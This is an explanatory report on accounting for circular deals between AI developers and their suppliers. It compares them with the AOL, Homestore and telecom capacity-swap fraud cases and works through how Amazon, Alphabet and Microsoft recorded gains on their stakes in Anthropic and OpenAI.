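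If nobody can estimate the value of what the cloud company receives for its $1 billion, the company would have to deduct the whole amount from its $800 million of sales, leaving revenue of minus $200 million. ASC 606 doesn't cover negative revenue, and Deloitte considers it acceptable to record the shortfall as an expense under certain conditions. FASB decided in August 2026 not to take up the question, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 19 Meeting* (2026). Few suppliers are likely to face this problem, because a startup's funding round usually gives them some basis for an estimate.

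### When the deal sets the share price

The funding round is also what makes the estimate unreliable. An auditor who wants evidence of what the shares are worth will naturally look at the price in the latest round, but the latest round may be the very deal in question. With F for the face value of the credits, the stated valuation is (C + F) / s. Putting that into the revenue formula gives:

revenue = s × (C + F) / s − C = F

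Revenue always equals the face value of the credits. If the cloud company doubled its list price, as in the earlier example, the stated valuation would rise to $18 billion and revenue to $1.6 billion, although the computing and the shares would be the same. The test for tied cash fails in the same way. The cloud company paid $1 billion for a tenth of the startup, which is worth $1 billion at the round's valuation, so there is no excess to deduct.

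The auditor needs a price from outside the deal. The best one is what other investors paid in cash for the same shares at the same time. If there were no such investors, the auditor can look at what customers pay in cash for the computing. Cloud companies make many cash sales, so they could easily pass a test like the one in EITF 99-17. If similar customers pay 60% of list price, that test would give revenue of $480 million without anyone having to value the startup. Under ASC 606, the price of the computing is only a fallback, but an auditor can still use it to check the estimate of the shares' value.

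The cloud company needs to value only the shares it received, not the whole startup. It therefore avoids the other error described earlier, pricing employees' common shares as if they had an investor's protections. If the cloud company's own shares have such protections, it can properly include the value of those protections in the share price.

The problem has mostly gone away for Anthropic. Its shares now have a market price, and deducting everything its three cloud suppliers may invest under the latest agreements would reduce their committed sales by only about a fifth. The hard cases are private startups whose main investor is also their supplier.

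None of these tests measures whether the customer could have paid without the supplier's help. The closest is a rule, mentioned in Deloitte's *Step 3*, that a sales contract counts only if the supplier will probably collect substantially all the money due. An investment by the supplier makes that condition easier to meet because it gives the customer cash.

### Azure credits that brought in little revenue

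Credits don't have to inflate revenue. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI included a lot of credits, so OpenAI could train its models practically for free. The technology news site The Information saw internal data showing that OpenAI had "barely generated revenue" as an Azure customer, although the investment had looked like a big win for Microsoft's cloud.

That is closest to the bottom row of the table. If Microsoft had counted the credits at face value as OpenAI used them, they would have appeared as substantial sales. The explanation may simply be that internal sales data can differ from published accounts. The evidence also covers only one early deal.

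Outsiders have little information about the later deals. Microsoft gives a single total for OpenAI, and Alphabet refers to an unnamed company. Both disclosures are much less detailed than the split between cash and shares that Amazon published for 2000.

### Warrants and guarantees for customers

The test for payments to customers covers the warrants AMD gave OpenAI to buy AMD shares. FASB (2025) explains that warrants granted to a customer reduce the supplier's revenue unless they pay for a distinct good or service. OpenAI earns the warrants largely by installing AMD's chips, so AMD should subtract the value of the warrants from its chip revenue.

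The supplier values the warrants on the day it grants them, and later changes in its share price don't affect the deduction. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that AMD's warrants were worth $100 a share when it granted them, after allowing for the chance that some would never become usable. If OpenAI earned all 160 million, AMD would deduct $16 billion from its revenue. If AMD's share price had reached $600 by then, OpenAI's shares would be worth $96 billion, but AMD would still deduct only $16 billion. The remaining $80 billion would come at the expense of AMD's other shareholders without reducing its revenue.

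It is debatable whether revenue would then be too high, because on the day of the deal nobody knew the shares would rise, and $16 billion was a fair estimate of what AMD was giving away.

FASB changed the rules for such warrants in May 2025. CFO Dive reports that suppliers had been accounting for them in different ways, some of which delayed revenue enough to make the figures less useful to investors. The new rules treat more purchase targets as performance conditions, so the supplier estimates whether the customer will meet them. If AMD expected OpenAI to stop after one gigawatt, it would deduct only the warrants tied to that gigawatt.

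A supplier that helps its customer borrow may also have to report less revenue. In one of Deloitte's examples, a supplier pays a finance company to give its customer a cheaper loan. The fee counts as a payment to the customer, so the supplier deducts it from the sale. If the supplier guarantees the loan instead, it has to check whether separate rules on guarantees apply. If they don't, it has to consider whether it will probably collect the full price or may end up accepting less.

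Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio buildings and Broadcom's for Anthropic's chips both raise this kind of question, because each directly benefits a company between the chipmaker and the AI developer. In August 2026, FASB began a project on payments that a supplier makes on behalf of a customer, or to its customer's customer, and told its staff to draft a standard. The project isn't specific to AI, but it could affect deals that involve several companies in the chain.

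### What regulators have done so far

FASB's Investor Advisory Committee discussed the circular nature of AI deals in November 2025, according to Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026). The committee is advisory, so its discussion didn't change any rule.

The SEC has concentrated on what companies tell investors. In May 2026 Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the agency, said that its staff were getting many accounting questions about data-center financing. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing* (2026) quotes York as saying that investors benefit when they understand how a "single transaction ties together". This makes sense for circular deals because the revenue, the investment and the purchase commitment can appear in different parts of the accounts, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the deal is circular.

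In October, David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). His main concern was whether companies were accurately disclosing the information that matters to investors. Neither the SEC staff's earlier guidance on AI disclosure nor an advisory committee's proposal was a Commission rule (EconoTimes, 2026, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*).

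The SEC is also investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to US media reports in November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* says the inquiry is at an early stage, its focus is unclear, and it could end without charges. One possible subject is a change in how Nvidia reports its sales by country. The article does not connect the inquiry to Nvidia's investments in its customers.

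## Round-trip sales at AOL, Homestore and the telecom carriers

A supplier can lawfully record revenue from a customer it has funded, provided the customer wants the product and the accounts reflect what was actually exchanged. In the early 2000s the SEC brought fraud cases against several companies that had funded purchases their customers did not want, and had hidden from auditors that the funding and the purchases were linked. Much of this section comes from the SEC's allegations, which AOL's parent and Qwest settled without admitting or denying them.

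### How AOL paid for its own advertising

America Online (AOL), an internet provider that also sold advertising, agreed in January 2000 to merge with the media group Time Warner. The online advertising market began to shrink that year, while the merger was pending. The SEC's *Complaint* (2008) against four former AOL executives alleged that they made up the shortfall by giving other companies the means to buy AOL's advertising.

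One of those companies was Veritas, which made data-storage software. In the summer of 2000, AOL wanted an unlimited license for all of Veritas's products. AOL suggested that Veritas buy advertising, but Veritas refused because it had no budget or need for it. By mid-September they had agreed on $30 million for the license, a 65% discount. On September 29, the day they planned to sign, AOL offered to pay $20 million more for the license if Veritas would buy $20 million of advertising, and Veritas agreed.

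| | Agreed in mid-September | Signed on September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| AOL pays for the license | $30 million | $50 million |
| Veritas pays for advertising | Nothing | $20 million |
| Net cash from AOL to Veritas | $30 million | $30 million |
| AOL's advertising revenue | None | $20 million |
| Veritas's revenue from AOL | $30 million | $50 million |

AOL's dealmakers had written that morning that the trade had "no net benefit to anyone", but each company could now report $20 million more revenue. AOL could spread its extra cost over the three years of the license. By mid-January 2001 it had already recorded $7 million of the advertising revenue but still had no plan for where Veritas's advertisements would run.

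The big discount probably made the deal easier to disguise. If $30 million was 65% off, the full price was about $86 million, so $50 million still looked like a 42% discount.

AOL wrote separate contracts and internal summaries for the license it bought from Veritas and the advertising it sold to Veritas, as if the two deals were unrelated. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, saw that the companies had signed both at once and wanted to test whether the prices were fair. According to the SEC, AOL's head of accounting policy said they were and did not mention that the license price had risen at the last minute from $30 million to $50 million. AOL also withheld the page that showed the increase. One of its executives then assured Veritas's auditors in writing that the license did not depend on any purchase from AOL.

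This deal was modeled on one between AOL and Sun Microsystems, which made AOL's network equipment. In June 2000 Sun offered an extra 15% discount if AOL ordered another $250 million of equipment. AOL turned down the discount, worth $37.5 million, and instead had Sun "buy" that much advertising with free equipment. The SEC's *Complaint* (2005) against Time Warner alleges that AOL charged 175% more than its list price for the advertisements, which would have cost about $13.6 million at list price. Sun had little reason to negotiate, since it was paying with a discount it had already offered.

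The AOL department that ran the network had to pay the inflated prices out of its own budget, and it complained repeatedly to senior finance executives. One of its slides listed the Veritas license as a $30 million deal with a $20 million "ad revenue gross-up".

Sometimes the advertising was almost worthless. AOL wanted to record revenue from the Spanish telecom company Telefónica before the end of 2000, so it made a banner itself and linked it to a page that contained only the company's misspelled name.

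AOL also recorded $36.3 million from two legal settlements as advertising sales, after Ticketmaster and the British company Wembley each agreed to pay AOL to end a dispute. This misled investors about demand just as round-trip sales did, although the money did not start with AOL.

The largest sums came from Bertelsmann, a German media company that had the right to sell AOL its stake in their European joint venture for $6.75 billion. AOL could choose to pay in shares, so Bertelsmann offered to pay for a promise of cash. AOL instead asked Bertelsmann to buy $400 million of advertising, which Bertelsmann's staff called "rubbish". AOL recorded the $400 million as advertising revenue, while Bertelsmann recorded it as a reduction in the sale price of its stake.

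### The case against Time Warner

In July 2002 the Washington Post published an investigation by Alec Klein into unconventional deals that had increased AOL's advertising revenue, including the settlement with Wembley. AOL defended its accounting. That October, while the SEC was investigating, the merged company announced that it would remove $190 million of revenue, most of it online advertising, from its past accounts.

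In March 2005 the SEC charged Time Warner with fraud (SEC 2005). It also alleged that the company had inflated AOL's subscriber numbers and helped three other companies mislead their own investors. Time Warner agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, restate its results to remove about $500 million more in advertising revenue, and let an independent examiner review its accounting. A third restatement in 2006 removed another $584 million, bringing the total for the three restatements to about $1.26 billion.

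AOL had settled an earlier accounting case in May 2000, when the SEC ordered it not to break the reporting rules again. The SEC alleged that the new violations began within weeks of that order.

In May 2008 the SEC (2008) sued eight former executives, and four of them settled at once. David Colburn, who had run AOL's dealmaking unit, agreed to give up $3.2 million, including interest, and pay a $750,000 penalty. He also accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. CFO magazine reported that a lawyer for Michael Kelly, the former finance chief, rejected the SEC's claims. Kelly settled in 2011.

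### Homestore's three-party deals

Homestore ran a property listings website and, like AOL, faced falling demand for advertising. At first it made two-party swaps, buying something from another company that then bought advertising from Homestore for about the same amount. In early 2001 its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, decided that Homestore could record only the net amount from several of these swaps. The SEC alleged that Homestore's managers then brought in more companies so that the auditor would not see the connection.

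In the first half of 2001, the money moved in three steps:

1. Homestore paid 16 vendors a total of $49.8 million for software licenses, marketing rights and other things it mostly did not need.
2. As an unwritten condition, the vendors spent $45.1 million on advertising with AOL.
3. AOL kept a fee and bought advertising from Homestore on behalf of other companies. Homestore recorded $36.7 million of revenue.

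The vendors kept $4.7 million and AOL $8.4 million, so Homestore gave up $13.1 million in cash to report $36.7 million in sales. (AOL paid back about $1.4 million of this in referral fees, which Homestore left out of its accounts to avoid attracting the auditor's attention.)

Homestore could report a profit on these deals because it spread the cost of its purchases over two to five years. If the average was four years, the first year's expense would be about $12 million. With $36.7 million of revenue, Homestore would report a profit of about $24 million on deals that lost it $13 million in cash.

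In one example from a shareholder lawsuit, reported by the Los Angeles Business Journal, Homestore allegedly paid SFX Technologies $2.03 million for "worthless technology". SFX spent $2 million of it on AOL advertising and kept $30,000. AOL owed Homestore half of the $2 million under a marketing agreement.

In a separate complaint against three finance executives, the SEC described how they hid the round-trip deals. They chose privately held vendors, hoping these would attract less scrutiny, and asked them to buy the AOL advertising through a separate company. One executive told a subordinate to "scrub" websites that could have revealed the connection.

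Deals through AOL and a second advertising company, L90, inflated Homestore's advertising revenue by 64% over the first three quarters of 2001. Homestore later cut its total reported revenue for that period by $119 million, including about $46 million from these deals.

The SEC eventually sued 14 people, and federal prosecutors charged nine of them with crimes, according to the SEC's *Clayton Chan, Gregory Antoniono and Geoffrey Infeld*. The SEC (2003) announced in September that three former executives would plead guilty. Sophia Losh, a senior vice president, agreed to repay $530,119 and pay a $120,000 fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *7 in Homestore Case Agree to Settle Charges*. The SEC also sued the former chief executive, Stuart Wolff, alleging that he made about $11 million from stock options during the fraud.

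Inman (2004) reported that in 2003 a federal court dismissed Homestore shareholders' claims against AOL, L90 and another business partner. The SEC's charges against Time Warner, however, included aiding Homestore's fraud.

### Swaps of network capacity

Telecom carriers made similar deals with capacity on their fiber-optic networks. Qwest and Global Crossing sold other carriers the right to use a set amount of it, often for 20 years or more. By 1999 the industry had built too much fiber, and better equipment let each strand of Qwest's fiber carry 256 times as much as before. Many carriers began buying capacity only from carriers that bought a similar amount from them.

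Such a trade can make sense. A carrier with spare capacity in America, for example, might exchange some of it for capacity in Asia instead of laying a cable. The chair of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations acknowledged the benefits of such trades in principle when opening a hearing on "highly questionable" ones by Qwest and Global Crossing.

The accounting made swaps attractive even when neither carrier needed the capacity. Suppose two carriers sell each other 20 years of similar capacity for $100 million. If each records its sale immediately and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, each reports $100 million of revenue and $5 million of expense from the purchase in the first year. (Each should also record the cost of the capacity it gave up.)

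Qwest accounted for its swaps this way. The SEC's *Complaint* alleged that it should have recorded no revenue from them, because it was exchanging similar assets and usually had no use for what it received. Its salespeople bought $70 million of capacity in Japan while its engineers, who didn't know about the purchases, were building along the same or similar routes. Qwest later studied the international capacity it had acquired in swaps and concluded that two-thirds of it was worthless to the company. Employees also backdated contracts and secretly promised customers they could exchange their capacity later.

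The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest fraudulently recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue, a total that also included ordinary capacity sales and equipment sales. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty. The following March, the SEC (2005) sued Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, and eight other former officers and employees.

Global Crossing made some of these swaps with Qwest, but in its official accounts it spread the revenue over the life of each contract, so the swaps added little or nothing to its profit. However, it also published its own measure, "Cash Revenue", which counted the cash immediately and which analysts relied on. Swaps made up 66% of its capacity sales in the first quarter of 2001 and 91% in the second, according to the SEC's 2005 cease-and-desist order against the company.

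Global Crossing had told investors that it was buying from some of its customers, and had published totals for both sides. The SEC still found the disclosure inadequate because the company did not explain that its sales depended on its purchases, or that it was relying on these deals more and more. *SEC Concludes Global Crossing Investigation* (Converge Digest, 2005) reported that the SEC did not fine the company or find fraud. Three executives paid $100,000 each.

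The swaps also made Global Crossing's cash flow look healthier, because the company listed the cash it received under operations and the cash it paid under investments. In the first quarter of 2001, it reported that operations brought in $21 million of cash. Without the swaps, operations would have used $354 million.

Tied cash can have the same effect today. If a cloud company invests $1 billion in a startup that spends $800 million of it on computing from that company, the cash flow statement lists the investment under investing activities and the cash from the sales under operating activities. There is nothing improper about this, but someone who looks only at cash from operations sees the $800 million come in but not the $1 billion go out.

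In other ways, selling computing to an AI startup is quite different from swapping network capacity. The cloud company receives money or shares, not similar computing, and records revenue as it supplies the service instead of all at the start. Amazon and Anthropic do buy from each other, but Amazon sells computing and Anthropic sells AI models. A closer equivalent would be two cloud companies renting similar machines to each other at the same price. They would have more reason to do so if they had many idle machines, as the carriers had idle fiber.

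### Would AI deals pass the same tests?

No authority has publicly alleged fraud in the deals between AI developers and their suppliers described so far. But the cases against AOL, Homestore and the carriers suggest that an investigator would look at the deals' business purpose, whether the prices were fair, any links between contracts, and what the companies disclosed.

In its 2005 complaint against Time Warner, the SEC said a company should not record revenue from money that merely goes around in a circle if the customer does not want or need the product, would not normally buy it at that time, or buys more than it needs. AI developers clearly want computing, since they could not serve their customers without it.

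Nobody knows yet whether AI developers such as Anthropic will need all the computing they have promised to buy, but overestimating demand is not fraud. According to the SEC, WorldCom, another of AOL's partners, told AOL in an email that it would place advertisements "even though we don't need them". No comparable evidence has come out about an AI developer.

The supplier also needs a reason to want what it gets in return. Qwest bought useless capacity to close sales. An AI supplier gets shares, and stakes in the leading developers have been valuable. The cloud company in the FTC study that put the cloud commitment first clearly cared a lot about the sales, but it may still have valued the shares.

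The Veritas deal left unusually clear evidence of an inflated price, because the license fee rose by two-thirds in a day while the terms stayed essentially the same. No comparable before-and-after price has been made public for any AI deal. The available evidence suggests that AI partners were not overcharged, since they received discounts, whereas AOL charged Sun far more than list price. The contract prices are secret, however, and an auditor with access to the drafts could check whether the price of computing rose when the investment was added.

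Companies are allowed to link an investment to a purchase. AOL allegedly broke the rules by writing the two contracts as if they were independent and misleading its auditors about the connection. AI companies have often announced the investment and the purchase together, and Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents that further money from Amazon depends on capacity milestones. Internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several companies saw the investments and purchases as linked, but there is no public evidence that anyone misled an auditor about these deals. Outsiders can't rule out unwritten side agreements, as with any contract.

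Disclosure is probably the most demanding test for AI suppliers, because Global Crossing failed it even though there was no finding that it had lied. To pass, a cloud company would need to disclose how much of its revenue comes from startups it has funded, whether those sales depend on the funding, and whether they can continue without it. Anthropic's filing contains part of this information for one startup, but Anthropic's suppliers publish less.

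A supplier may not have to explain all this, because the rules require only information that would matter to a reasonable investor. According to the SEC, AOL's executives tracked Bertelsmann's advertising to keep it below 10% of the company's revenue, the level at which they believed they would have to disclose it. A very large circular deal can stay under that level without anyone trying to hide it. Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google, for example, average about $17 billion a year, well below 10% of Alphabet's sales.

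## How a startup's higher valuation becomes its investor's profit

A supplier in a circular deal gets shares as well as sales, and a rise in the shares' value can add more to its reported profit than the sales do. In the running example, the cloud company records its 10% stake in the startup at $1 billion. If other investors then buy shares at a price that values the startup at $20 billion, the cloud company reports a $1 billion gain, ignoring dilution. The gain counts toward net profit but not toward operating income, which is the profit from ordinary business.

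Dilution makes the gain smaller. If the startup raises $2 billion in the new round, the $20 billion includes that money, and the cloud company's tenth shrinks to 9%. In general:

gain = recorded stake × ((new valuation − new money) / old valuation − 1)

Here that gives $1 billion × (18/10 − 1), or $800 million.

The gain also depends on how the cloud company recorded the original deal. If it valued the shares at what the startup would have paid in cash for the credits, it recorded the stake at $680 million, and the same round (again ignoring dilution) produces a gain of $1.32 billion. A company that recorded revenue cautiously therefore reports a larger investment gain later.

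### Shares, notes and the equity method

US accounting rules treat the same rise in a startup's valuation differently depending on what the investor holds.

An investor that holds *shares* in a private startup and has little influence over it usually records them at cost. It updates that value when the same or similar shares are priced in a genuine sale, usually the next funding round. The whole change is included in the investor's profit for that quarter. Between rounds, the recorded value stays the same unless the investor decides the stake is impaired, meaning worth less than its recorded value. Once the startup lists on a stock market, the investor values its shares at the market price at the end of every quarter.

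*Convertible notes* are loans that can turn into shares. An investor that classifies them as available for sale estimates their fair value every quarter. It records any gain in shareholders' equity, under accumulated other comprehensive income, and includes it in profit only when the notes convert or the investor sells them.

An investor uses the *equity method* when it has significant influence over the startup, which the rules generally presume when it holds at least 20% of the votes. The investor then records its share of the startup's profits and losses and mostly ignores the valuation. If a startup loses $3 billion in a year, an investor that owns 25% of it reports a $750 million loss, even if the startup's valuation doubled that year.

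| Holding | When its recorded value changes | Where a gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| Private shares, little influence | When a sale sets a new price, or on impairment | Profit |
| Listed shares, little influence | Every quarter, with the market price | Profit |
| Convertible notes available for sale | Every quarter, by estimate | Equity, until conversion or sale |
| Equity-method stake | Every quarter, with the startup's results | Profit, though an AI startup usually produces losses |

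Companies have reported gains on unsold shares as profit in this way only since 2018. Before then, they generally recorded stakes in private companies at cost, and they left gains on listed shares out of profit until they sold the shares.

The accounting for private shares reflects gains more readily than losses. A startup that is doing well raises money, which sets a new price for its shares, but one that is doing badly may put off its next round, as described earlier, leaving its investors to decide for themselves whether to write down the stake.

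### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon publishes unusually detailed figures on its stake in Anthropic. It invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and some of these notes have since become nonvoting preferred stock. The table shows what Amazon recorded in its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

| | December 31, 2025 | March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred stock | $14.8 billion | $32.0 billion |
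| Convertible notes | $45.8 billion | $42.2 billion |
| Total | $60.6 billion | $74.2 billion |
| Gain on the notes not yet in profit | $39.5 billion | $36.3 billion |

Amazon's $8.0 billion investment had thus gained about $66 billion by March 2026. Amazon had reported $29.6 billion of this as profit, in three steps. It reported $3.3 billion in early 2025, when some of its notes converted. Amazon (2025) reported another $9.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025, when a new funding round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, three times its March 2025 valuation. Amazon (2026) reported a further $16.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The remaining gain consists almost entirely of $36.3 billion that Amazon had not yet reported as profit.

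The $16.8 billion combines two gains. Anthropic's February funding round, at a $380 billion valuation, raised the recorded value of Amazon's Anthropic preferred stock by $12.3 billion. The other $4.5 billion came from notes that had cost Amazon roughly $400 million and converted that quarter into shares worth $4.9 billion. Most of the gain on the notes had built up earlier, but the conversion moved it into profit.

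The notes that didn't convert gained only about $1.3 billion that quarter, although Anthropic's valuation had doubled since September. Amazon's estimate of the notes' value takes "anticipated securities offerings" into account, so the December estimate probably already reflected much of the February round. Under the rule for private shares, Amazon can't anticipate a round this way, so the shares' value rises all at once.

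The gain was much larger in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money. Amazon held $32.0 billion of preferred stock and had just bought $5 billion more at the February price. The formula above gives a gain of $37 billion × (900/380 − 1), or $50.6 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon recorded about $50.5 billion. Amazon also invested another $5 billion in the new round, bringing its total investment to $18 billion by June.

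Gains on its Anthropic stake made up about 45% to 48% of Amazon's profit in the first nine months of 2026, so "about half" is fair but a little high. Amazon's net income was $30.3 billion in the first quarter, $62.6 billion in the second and $20.7 billion in the third, for a total of $113.6 billion. The Anthropic gains in the first two quarters were $67.3 billion before tax, or 59% of that total. But net income is measured after tax, and Amazon's tax bill for the first half included $15.9 billion that it attributed mainly to the increase in the value of its Anthropic stake. Subtracting that tax leaves $51.4 billion, or 45% of net income. The share rises to 48% if all of the other income in the second quarter is counted, which Amazon (2026) reported as $53.4 billion, "primarily" from Anthropic.

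In the third quarter, Anthropic held no new round at a higher price. Amazon's operating income rose 61% from a year earlier, from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion, but its net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion. Amazon (2026) attributed the decline mainly to the $9.5 billion gain it had recorded on Anthropic a year earlier. Net income was a poor guide to Amazon's business, because it tripled in the spring and fell in the summer, while the cloud business grew faster in the summer.

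None of these gains brought in cash. To calculate its first-quarter cash from operations, Amazon started with net income of $30.3 billion and subtracted $15.6 billion of non-operating income. In the 12 months to September, its free cash flow (the cash left after buying property and equipment) was minus $42.4 billion, mainly because of spending on AI. To spend the gains on data centers, Amazon would have to sell its Anthropic shares or borrow against them.

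### The loss in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's rise in value also produced a large loss in its own accounts. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lost $80.7 billion on that revenue in the first half of 2026. According to EconoTimes, $72.4 billion of the loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes, derivative liabilities and "simple agreements for future equity" (SAFEs), in which investors pay now for shares they will receive later.

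Suppose a startup valued at $10 billion borrows $100 million with a note that can convert into 1% of its shares. If the valuation doubles, those shares are worth $200 million. If the startup records the note at fair value, its liability rises from $100 million to $200 million and it reports a $100 million loss. It hasn't paid any cash, but the other shareholders will bear the loss because they will own less of the company when the note converts.

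A company generally records nothing when its stock becomes more valuable, because stock is not a debt. Amazon's $12.3 billion gain was on preferred stock, so it doesn't illustrate the principle Cape Fear Advisors cited it for, that "the investor's gain is the issuer's charge." The principle does hold for notes, but the two companies record the change in different places. Anthropic's loss on the notes reduces its profit, while Amazon's gain stays in equity until the notes convert. Adding the two companies' profits together therefore doesn't cancel out the valuation change.

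Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards Anthropic as profitable. He points out that its first-half cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion, and calls the notes "already de facto converted". This reading of the charge is sensible, but it leaves a loss of about $8.3 billion to explain. Some of that may also be non-cash, such as shares given to employees. Anyone who ignores the $72.4 billion loss as a paper entry should also ignore Amazon's $50.5 billion gain when judging how either business is performing.

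### Alphabet: Anthropic or SpaceX?

Alphabet, Google's parent, has reported larger investment gains than Amazon, but they come from several companies. AllMind's *Google's business did great* puts the gains at $36.9 billion and net income at $62.6 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and names Anthropic, SpaceX and the data company Databricks as sources of the gains.

Alphabet's net income was $112.1 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that $77.1 billion of this, or 69%, came from investment gains, which were $99 billion before tax. Without them, Alphabet would have earned $35 billion.

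SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite company, and it also sells computing to Anthropic, so a gain on its shares is weak evidence about circular deals. Fortune (2026) attributed the second-quarter gain mostly to SpaceX, which listed its shares in June, but Roytburg found it unclear how much of the gain came from SpaceX.

Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX allow a rough estimate of its gains. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that court documents put Google's Anthropic stake at about 14%. If Alphabet carried the whole stake as shares at the February price, the spring round would have added about $73 billion to its value. Roytburg puts the SpaceX stake at roughly 6% and SpaceX's valuation a year earlier at $400 billion, so the stake would have been worth $24 billion then. At the end of June, Alphabet held $94 billion of SpaceX shares that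 it couldn't freely sell, a rise of about $70 billion.

Those two figures add up to $143 billion, more than the $99 billion reported, so at least one must be too high. Alphabet probably recorded some of SpaceX's rise in earlier quarters, and the 14% may be out of date. If SpaceX contributed the full $70 billion, $29 billion is left. Anthropic therefore probably contributed between $29 billion and $73 billion, assuming that Alphabet's other holdings changed little.

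In the third quarter, SpaceX's share price fell by about 12%. Alphabet, which now has to value its stake at the market price, reported an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, compared with a $10.7 billion gain a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Operating income rose 30%, but net income fell 24%. *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Alphabet's earnings release never mentioned SpaceX. Investors learned that SpaceX was the main cause only when the finance chief said so on a call.

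Alphabet earned $201.2 billion over the nine months. If it paid tax on its first-quarter investment gains at the same rate as on its second-quarter gains, about $99 billion of that, or 49%, came from investments. This is close to Amazon's share, but an unknown part of Alphabet's investment profit is unrelated to selling computing to startups.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's losses

Microsoft uses the equity method to account for its stake in OpenAI, so OpenAI's rising valuation has added much less to its profit. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) puts Microsoft's investment at about $13 billion through early 2023. In October 2025 the companies valued the stake at roughly $135 billion. If Microsoft had held the stake as ordinary private shares and followed the same rule as Amazon, it could have reported gains of about $120 billion in total.

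Instead, Microsoft reported losses. In the quarter to September 2025, OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, to $27.7 billion.

The following quarter, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI added $7.6 billion to its net income, bringing it to $38.5 billion. Most of the increase came from a "dilution gain" when OpenAI restructured. An investor records such a gain when a startup issues shares at a price well above its net assets per share (net assets are what it owns minus what it owes). Suppose an investor owns 30% of a startup with net assets of $4 billion and records its stake at $1.2 billion. New investors then pay the startup $6 billion for new shares that make up 10% of the company. The original investor's stake falls to 27%, but the startup now has net assets of $10 billion, so the stake is recorded at $2.7 billion. The investor reports a gain of $1.5 billion without having sold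 any shares.

Microsoft also publishes a profit figure that excludes OpenAI. That figure rose only from $30.8 billion to $30.9 billion between those two quarters, while net income rose 39%.

Under the equity method, a supplier that partly owns a startup also records a share of the startup's losses, which partly offsets the revenue it gets from the startup. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, and OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which cites news reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. When OpenAI spends another dollar on Azure without earning it back from its own customers, Microsoft records a dollar of revenue but also about 27 cents of OpenAI's loss. Amazon and Google record no share of Anthropic's losses.

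Amazon and Google hold nonvoting stakes in Anthropic, which makes it easier for them to stay outside the equity method. They may well have accepted nonvoting shares for other reasons, such as avoiding trouble with competition regulators. They report their gains on Anthropic's shares but not the company's losses.

### Software companies with small stakes

A small early investment can grow to be worth more than a smaller company's annual profit. Zoom, which makes video-meeting software, invested about $51 million in Anthropic in 2023. In January 2026, analysts at the investment bank Baird estimated that the stake was worth $2 billion to $4 billion. Zoom's net profit for the year to January 2025 was about $1 billion. Anthropic's valuation has more than doubled since Baird's estimate.

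Salesforce, a business software company, also holds Anthropic shares through its venture fund. But it earned about $6 billion that year, so a gain of the same size would distort its results much less.

Neither company's investment is a circular deal as defined here. Both are customers that use Anthropic's models in their own products, and the money they invest doesn't come back to them as sales. Their gains can still mislead anyone who takes a jump in net profit as a sign that the software is selling better.

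### Who set the price?

Roytburg raises the concern that Google can help push up Anthropic's valuation and then report the increase as earnings. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, told Fortune he found it interesting that companies could "control or influence the value of one of their own assets."

In the running example, suppose no outsiders took part in the new round, and the cloud company itself bought another 5% of the startup for $1 billion of credits. That would set the valuation at $20 billion. The cloud company's older stake, diluted to 9.5%, would be worth $1.9 billion on paper. It could report a $900 million gain after a purchase that cost it only $400 million in computing. If the startup would have paid 60 cents in cash for each dollar of credits, the startup's real valuation in the round was $12 billion, and the older stake had gained just $140 million. An auditor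 ought to question a price like this, but a round in which the investor takes part can count as evidence of value.

For Anthropic, the record looks quite different. Financial investors led each of the rounds from 2025 on that preceded one of Amazon's big gains.

| Round | Stated valuation | Led by | Amazon's related gain in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | $3.3 billion |
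| September 2025 | $183 billion | Iconiq, with Fidelity and Lightspeed | $9.5 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | $16.8 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia and others | $50.5 billion |

Your AI Reference (2026) also lists Capital Group, Coatue and D1 among the leaders of the May round. None of these firms sells computing to Anthropic, so they had nothing to gain from its cloud bill. Amazon's $5 billion was about 8% of the money raised. These facts are good evidence that Amazon did not invent its own gains.

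The price in the May round isn't conclusive evidence of what Amazon's stake was worth. The company sold only about 7% of itself in that round, and Amazon applied the price to shares that it couldn't have sold at once without pushing the price down. Some of the firms that led the round, such as Coatue and Lightspeed, already owned shares from earlier rounds, so a higher price also raised the value of those shares. The new shares may also have carried protections that Amazon's lacked, in which case Amazon should have adjusted for the difference.

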